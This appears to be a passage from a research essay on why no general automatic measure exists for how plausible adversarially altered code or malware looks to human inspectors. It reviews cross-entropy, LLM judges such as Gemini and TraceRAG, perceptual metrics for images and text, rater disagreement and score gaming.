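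Some models of code are designed to adapt to repetition. *On the “naturalness” of buggy code* (2016) describes a cache model, which combines probabilities from a large collection of code with probabilities from the surrounding code. The more often the preceding tokens have occurred nearby, the more weight the local probabilities get, so the model would quickly assign repeated calls a high probability.

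Simple n-gram models like Risse and Böhme's have no such memory, so all ten calls would score 4 bits per token and the average for the method would rise to 3.5. Whether the same insertion scores as more or less natural would therefore depend on the model.

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* reports higher perplexity for dead code, but this doesn't contradict the repetition effect, because the calculation also predicts a rise after one insertion. The researchers tested whether a piece of dead code stood out in a function, not the effect of repeating it ten times in a row. None of these experiments tested many identical calls within one method, although existing attacks would make this easy. For example, a researcher could calculate the cross-entropy of methods before and after Chen and colleagues' attack fills them with empty log messages.

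A defender could also treat unusually low cross-entropy as a warning sign. This would catch the ten calls, but it would also flag legitimate generated code with many similar lines. Alternatively, the defender could score a method by its least predictable passage instead of its average. The first call would then count in full however many copies followed it, but so would every unusual line an honest programmer wrote.

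### Reading difficulty

Some evidence suggests that cross-entropy predicts how people read code, which would make it a more convincing stand-in for human judgement. In *Does Surprisal Predict Code Comprehension Difficulty?* (2020), Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan gave programmers pieces of code that did the same thing but differed in how predictable they were to a language model. The programmers took longer to answer questions correctly about the less predictable versions.

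Other metrics have done worse at predicting comprehension. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino et al., 2017) compared 121 metrics, including measures of readability and complexity, with how well developers understood Java methods. None of the metrics adequately captured understanding. Shi and colleagues cite another finding by Scalabrino and colleagues, that ordinary comments within code do not correlate with how well people understand it or think they understand it.

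The two results are compatible. Casalnuovo and colleagues compared versions of the same code, which keeps the difficulty of the task constant. RNC tries to do the same by comparing altered code with the original. Scalabrino and colleagues compared different methods, and how hard a method is to understand also depends on what it does and what the reader already knows.

Le-Cong and colleagues suggest adding readability and coding conventions to future measures of naturalness. This might well bring scores closer to the labels given by the developers in their study, who had to judge those two things. It would help less in detecting manipulation, because a difficult algorithm can take a long time to read without having been manipulated, and ten identical calls look odd even though they take almost no time to read.

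### Language models as judges

A defender can also ask a language model directly whether code is suspicious, instead of calculating probabilities. In Shi and colleagues' study, Android reviewers at Google scored how suspicious each decompiled function was before they saw Gemini 1.0 Ultra's score, so the model's scores can be compared with human judgement.

The model's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with those of the most experienced reviewers. The scores of the two less experienced groups had slightly lower correlations with them, at 0.80 and 0.78. The model's correlation with the average score of all the reviewers was 0.96, compared with 0.92 to 0.93 for each group of reviewers. The model therefore agreed with the reviewers on these functions about as well as they agreed with one another.

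The choice of functions probably raised all of these figures. The flagged functions differ clearly from those from popular apps, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve even if the model and the reviewers disagree about borderline cases. An ordinary app would contain more borderline functions and far fewer clear examples of malware.

The model gave two of the 40 functions from popular apps a suspicion score of 1, the lowest score above zero. All three reviewers of each function accepted the score, and the median of their earlier scores was also 1. Shi and colleagues therefore report a false alarm rate of 0%. This correction is reasonable, but zero errors in 40 functions are still compatible with a true rate of about 7%. Even a rate of 1% would be a nuisance, because an app with 5,000 harmless functions would produce about 50 false alarms.

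A judge's answer can also change when somebody repeats the request. In one case, Gemini declined to analyse a heavily obfuscated function, which the researchers counted as a missed detection. When they asked again, it often labelled the function suspicious because of the obfuscation. A defender who relied on the second answer might get false alarms on legitimate apps that use obfuscation.

Zhang and colleagues tested whole apps with TraceRAG, which used OpenAI's o3-mini model. They counted an app as flagged only if the report identified a specific malicious behaviour and explained how the code carried it out. They added this rule because the system sometimes warned of possible risks in harmless apps. A reader who took every warning seriously would therefore get more false alarms than the published results suggest.

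With the original labels, TraceRAG flagged a third of the benign apps. When Zhang and colleagues re-examined the 30 apps labelled benign, they concluded that eight of them were malicious. TraceRAG had flagged seven of these eight. The text of the paper implies the following counts:

| | Original labels | Revised labels |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps flagged | 70 of 70 | 77 of 78 |
| Benign apps flagged | 10 of 30 (33%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |

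(The precision and recall that the paper prints for the revised labels fit 70 of 71 malicious apps and 3 of 29 benign ones, as if the system had passed the seven relabelled apps as harmless. Both sets of counts give the same overall accuracy.)

Some of the corrections are convincing. One app labelled benign in 2014 silently downloaded an image into the phone's camera folder, and antivirus scanners classified the app as malicious in 2021. Another could send text messages without asking the user. But the researchers do not describe similarly checking the 70 apps labelled malicious, where mistakes in the labels could have lowered the system's score. Twenty-two benign apps are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate well, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 35%.

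The three remaining false alarms involved ordinary connections to a web address. TraceRAG had only the app's Java code and could not check what was at the address, so it inferred that the app was secretly downloading something. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model tends to treat ambiguous connections as malicious.

Neither judge received the app's stated purpose. Gemini received only a single function, without the store description, and its summaries sometimes reflected this limit. In one, Gemini described a function that finds the user's location and works out whether it is night, and called this harmless unless other code sent the data elsewhere. A reviewer would still have to find out whether such code existed and whether the app had a reason to know the time of day.

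Missing context also affected TraceRAG's findings on financial fraud. Its published error rates imply that it reported fraud in 32 of the 70 malicious apps, and that only 22 of these reports matched labels derived from VirusTotal. Zhang and colleagues explain that an app may send text messages for a good reason, such as verifying a login, and that the system can't always determine whether the user agreed. TraceRAG also lacked the button labels and screen layouts that would show whether an app misled people into paying.

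Later models will probably make fewer mistakes in analysing code than Gemini 1.0 Ultra or o3-mini, but they can't compare an app with its description unless they are given the description. A defender could give a model the description, screens and manifest along with the code, and ask which parts don't belong. The model might then flag weather code in a torch app, though the attacker may have written the description too. Shi et al. and Zhang et al. asked their models about suspicious or malicious behaviour, not about signs of alteration, so their results don't show how often a model would detect harmless code added to mislead a classifier.

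## Why no general automatic measure exists

A general measure of plausibility would score how genuine any program looks to the person inspecting it. Pierazzi and colleagues thought that plausibility may be hard to verify automatically, and called it "more subjective than semantic equivalence". The CCC score and cross-entropy both fall short of such a measure, but this doesn't show that every other attempt must fail. Several arguments suggest that other attempts would fail too, although most of them rule out less than they seem to.

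### Code has no perceptual distance

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually measure the size of a change with a p-norm. If an attacker changes s colour values in an image by the same amount a, the norm is

‖x − x₀‖ₚ = a · s^(1/p)

where x₀ is the original image and x the altered one. With p = 1, the norm adds up all the changes, and a larger p gives more weight to the biggest ones. Researchers commonly assume that people can't see a change whose norm is below some threshold.

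Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, wrote that with code "there is no analogous notion of a change imperceptible to a human". They therefore restricted the attacker to changes that preserve the program's behaviour. When they added a few logging statements to one Java function, a model that suggests function names changed its suggestion from "indexOfTarget" to "search".

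Anyone who compares two versions of a program can see every character that differs, and the number of differences is a poor guide to how odd the new version looks. In an example from Le-Cong and colleagues, a short function multiplies two numbers, and the altered version renames one of them from "val1" to "b5saeqw1". This changes a single name, but it would puzzle almost any programmer. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, argue that changing 100 bytes of a file is not inherently more obvious than changing 10. If the bytes are in a comment on a web page, the page looks the same however many of them the attacker changes. (Somebody who reads the page's source code would see the comment, of course.)

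This is a good argument against measuring plausibility by counting changed lines or bytes. But p-norms don't match human perception of images well either, so it doesn't show that code is different in kind from images. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had people increase a distortion step by step until they could just tell the picture from the original. They analysed the answers of the 42 participants who passed the attention checks.

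Two of the distortions changed 288 red values each. One scattered the changes across the picture, and the other concentrated them around the animal's eyes. For a photograph of a cat, the median participant noticed the scattered changes at a = 62 and those around the eyes at a = 37. Participants thus found these two changes equally noticeable, but since s is 288 for both, their p-norms differ by a factor of 62/37 ≈ 1.7 whatever the value of p. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that a change with a small norm can greatly alter what people see, for example if it removes an important edge.

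Sen and colleagues also rejected some more sophisticated measures, including the distance between two images in a neural network's internal representation. But *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) calls image-quality metrics a solid alternative to p-norms. The two findings are compatible, since a metric can be inexact and still much better than a p-norm. People also seem to agree on which images look similar. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants chose the five pictures closest to an original, and their choices were consistent with one another. Researchers designing an image metric therefore have a shared judgement to aim for.

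Text is like code in that an attacker can't change a word invisibly. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) compared three automatic similarity scores with people's judgements of whether altered sentences had kept their meaning. For sentences with one to three changed words, the correlations between the scores and those judgements ranged from 0.33 to 0.59.

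*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) warns against using perplexity to measure whether people would notice a change. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd" has 1,045, although the typo leaves the meaning intact. The example shows that perplexity does not measure meaning, but it is less convincing about noticeability, because many readers would spot a typo in a four-word sentence.

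In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge reviews that nine attacks had altered by replacing words. The readers thought a computer had altered 60% of these texts, compared with 21% of the originals. An automatic grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, but when readers compared altered texts with their originals, they said the attack had introduced errors in 40.6%. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar checkers can't replace human readers.

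The paper also reports that readers found fewer errors when an attack had changed more words, while the checker found more. This may be a mistake in processing the answers. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. The attack with the most reported errors on this question (53.8%) had the fewest when readers could compare the texts (16.4%), and the attack with the fewest (23.7%) then had the most (55.4%). If the researchers had counted "yes" on this question as meaning that the text contained errors, that would explain both this reversal and the disagreement with the checker. The checker would then have agreed with readers about the trend, though it would still have missed many of the errors they saw.

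Measures for images and text are also imperfect, but the same problem is harder for code because code lacks a perceptual distance.

### A program's purpose may not be in its code

Suppose a developer publishes the same file twice, once described as a messaging app and once as a torch app. A reviewer accepts the SMS permission in the messaging app but questions it in the torch app. A score computed only from the file is the same for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Better analysis of the code can't correct this, because the reviewer's judgments differ only because of the description.

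The example is slightly artificial, since a real app's screens and text usually reveal much of its purpose. A score for a whole app can therefore use more information than a score for a single function. The problem also arises with text. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, use a list of requirements for realistic altered text, including that the text must not look suspicious in its context. Their example is an attacker who replaces a word in a modern English academic paper with a synonym from Shakespeare's time. The same word would not look suspicious in an edition of *Hamlet*.

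An automatic measure could account for purpose by using the software's description as well as its code, as WHYPER did for permissions and CHABADA did for API calls. The argument from purpose therefore rules out a score that uses code alone, but not an automatic measure with more information.

However, some of that information may be unavailable. *MARS* (2026) points out that examining a file can show what a program can do without showing whether it ever does it, and that a monitored run records only the behaviour the test conditions trigger. If a torch app sends messages only in one country, a report from a run elsewhere won't include them, so a measure that relies on that report can't compare them with the app's purpose.

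### Inspectors can disagree about which change is odder

Inspectors don't always agree on which of two programs looks more suspicious, so one score can't serve all of them. If they differed only in how strict they were, one score could work, with a lower threshold for stricter inspectors.

No single plausibility score can match every inspector's judgment, because inspectors don't all see the same things. For example, an attacker might rename a local variable to "b5saeqw1" in one version of an app and add a single unnecessary message to the system log in another. A code reviewer would probably find the variable name odder. A malware analyst with the released app normally can't see the name, because compilation has removed it, but can still see the log message, and so would rank the two versions in the opposite order.

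Experience also changes people's judgements. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers with professional proficiency in English suspected 64.6% of the altered texts, while native speakers suspected 57.0% and readers with limited proficiency 54.8%. The researchers describe the professional group as more accurate, but these figures cover only altered texts, so the group may have suspected more texts of every kind. A measure based on suspicion rising steadily with proficiency would have been wrong for these readers. Experts and novices in the sandbox game also drew different conclusions from the same antivirus results.

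A measure can allow for such differences by estimating

P(suspicion | program, description, inspector, tools, time)

which is the probability that a certain kind of inspector becomes suspicious of a program with the given description, tools and time. This quantity is well defined, and an experimenter could estimate it by showing the program to enough inspectors of that kind. A score that is supposed to hold for every inspector has no such definition.

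Sen and colleagues made a similar choice when they defined an ideal observer with the median perception of the population. But their participants could always look back at the original picture, and the researchers acknowledge that a real inspector may not have it. So even for images, a measure that works in one situation may not work in another.

### There are few human verdicts to test a measure against

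To show that a measure works, researchers have to compare it with people's verdicts. Few such verdicts exist for altered code, and none of the published ones concern adversarially altered malware. The developers in Le-Cong and colleagues' survey also agreed with one another only fairly well.

Research on text suggests that human judgments may be scarce even when they are easy to collect. Anyone who reads English can judge an altered film review, yet of 16 earlier papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues compared, eight had asked between two and six people and three had asked nobody. Dyrmishi and colleagues say their much larger survey contradicts the overly optimistic conclusions of earlier small studies. Several experiments on code had only three or four participants, so their results could also prove too optimistic.

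Disagreement between raters makes it harder to recognise a good measure. Suppose that half of the programs in a test would look suspicious to most inspectors, but that each program's label comes from a small panel and is wrong with probability ε. If the errors are independent of the measure's scores, a measure with a true AUC of A will appear to have an AUC of

A′ = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(A − ½)

To see why, pick one program labelled suspicious and one labelled unsuspicious. If both labels are right, the measure puts the pair in the correct order with probability A. If both are wrong, it seems to succeed with probability 1 − A. If one is wrong, both programs really belong to the same group, and the measure does no better than a coin toss. The formula is the average of these cases, weighted by how often each occurs. With ε = 0.2, it gives:

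| True AUC | Apparent AUC |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |

A researcher who finds an AUC of 0.74 can't tell from the AUC alone whether a very good measure was tested against unreliable labels or a mediocre one against reliable labels. Real labeling errors are probably more common for borderline programs, whose scores are also close together, so these errors may lower the AUC less than the table suggests.

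Researchers could stop treating disagreement as error and have the measure predict the share of inspectors who become suspicious. If 40% of reviewers would question a program, a measure that says 40% is exactly right. But the true share is expensive to find out. With five reviewers, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 5) ≈ 0.22, so a panel could easily contain no suspicious reviewers or four. To get within 10 percentage points of the true share with 95% confidence, an experimenter needs about

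0.4 × 0.6 × (1.96 / 0.1)² ≈ 92

reviewers for each program. Le-Cong and colleagues spent around 800 US dollars on five ratings for each of their changes. At that rate, 92 ratings for each would cost nearly 15,000 dollars. Malware analysts would presumably charge more than this, and an app takes far longer to examine than a small code change.

An experimenter can reduce the cost by pooling results from similar programs. The lack of human verdicts is therefore a practical obstacle that money and willing analysts could remove. Without these verdicts, nobody can currently show that a measure works for altered malware, even if an existing one does.

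### Attackers can aim at the score

Attackers who know how a score works can choose changes that raise it. Suppose that a score is S = Q + E, where Q is how genuine a program would look to people and E is the score's error, and that Q and E are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. If an attacker produces many versions and keeps the one with the highest score, on average half of that version's advantage over a typical one comes from E, so it is more convincing than a typical version, but only by half as much as its score suggests.

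The score becomes much less useful if an attacker can change E without changing Q, because it can then keep rising while the program looks no better to people, or even looks worse. For example, a row of identical calls can lower a method's cross-entropy and still look odd to a reader.

Researchers who attack text classifiers already face this problem when they compare their methods. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) describes an attack that directly optimises two measures of how little it has changed a text. Comparing it with its rivals on those measures alone would have favoured it, because the rivals did not optimise them. The researchers therefore added four other measures, including perplexity and human ratings. But other attacks optimise perplexity directly, so it isn't always a neutral check either.

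Malware classifiers face the same pressure from attackers, but defenders still find them useful, retraining them and keeping some details private. They could do the same with a plausibility score, provided that they regularly compared it with new human verdicts. Pressure from attackers is a strong reason not to rely on a fixed, published formula, but it doesn't rule out a useful score.

### Undecidability is the wrong reason

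An adversarial modification has to preserve the software's behaviour, and whether it does so is undecidable in general. This does not by itself show that a measure of plausibility is mathematically impossible.

But preserving behaviour and looking plausible are separate conditions. An inspector judges plausibility by reading a limited amount of code for a limited time, often without the original program. Predicting that judgement may be difficult, but the undecidability of equivalence does not make it impossible.

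Undecidability means only that no algorithm is right about every program. Tests of behaviour can still be informative about the programs that people actually inspect. Undecidability applies more directly to behaviour than to plausibility, so if it doesn't rule out useful tests of behaviour, it doesn't by itself rule out a useful measure of plausibility.

The argument is right that a measure would sometimes fail if it needed to know whether a piece of code can ever run, because no tool can always work that out. But the measure only has to predict what an analyst will think, and the analyst can't always work it out either.

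In another result from complexity theory, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proved that finding the most damaging sequence of program changes is PSPACE-hard, which means that no efficient method is likely to solve every case. This describes how hard the attacker's search is, and does not show that the plausibility of the changes cannot be measured. They also cite a proof that finding adversarial examples for image classifiers is NP-complete, yet researchers can still measure, imperfectly, how similar two images look.

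### Narrow checks and language models

The best case for automation begins with checks that each test for something limited. In their 2022 study, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran altered texts through a proofreading service, which was very good at its intended job of finding misspelt words. It filtered out 87.4% of the texts from an attack that changes individual characters, but only 7.3% of those from TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms.

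Passing the check did not make a text convincing. In the 2023 survey, readers suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts. The two studies used different collections of text, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for the proofreading service to be a good substitute for readers.

Software raises many limited questions of this kind. A program can list manifest entries without code, permissions without matching calls, and unused methods. A language model could then judge whether these findings fit with the code, screens and description. This would answer the argument from purpose, and the defender could also specify which inspector the model should simulate and how much time that inspector has.

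Language models have done well at some related tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, reports that a language model's scores for translations between programming languages correlated with human scores at 0.81, compared with 0.34 for the best traditional metric. This suggests that models can detect qualities that simple formulas miss.

The results are less encouraging for other tasks. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions were correct, and compared five models' ratings of code summaries with those of nine people. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it frequently misjudged both the code and the summaries. Current models are much more capable, so these results are weak evidence of how often they would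 be wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that a judge's decisions depend on the choice of model, the format of the task and the wording of the prompt, and this problem may last longer. A judge could then rate an attacker's program plausible under one prompt and implausible under another, without any change in how people see it.

*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) describes an LLM judge that overlooked the context. The task was to summarise what a piece of code does without going into detail. People gave the summary a low score because it listed variable names and internal steps, but the model praised it and gave it full marks for readability. Code transplanted from a weather app into a torch app could similarly mislead a judge, because each part is well written and only the combination is wrong.

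None of these comparisons examined whether somebody had tampered with a program. Evaluations of malware systems don't cover this question either. *Malaika* (2026), for instance, uses language-model agents to explain what malware does, and its evaluation covers the accuracy of the reported behaviours, the stability of the results and the cost. To support automation, researchers would have to show that a model can predict which altered apps analysts find suspicious, including apps altered to fool the model.

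Models may become very useful for detecting adversarial modifications without ever measuring how plausible those modifications look to people. Suppose a model correctly flags a transplanted settings screen that 95 of 100 analysts would overlook. The warning would help a defender, but the model would be wrong as a measure of plausibility, because the app looks genuine to nearly everyone who inspects it.
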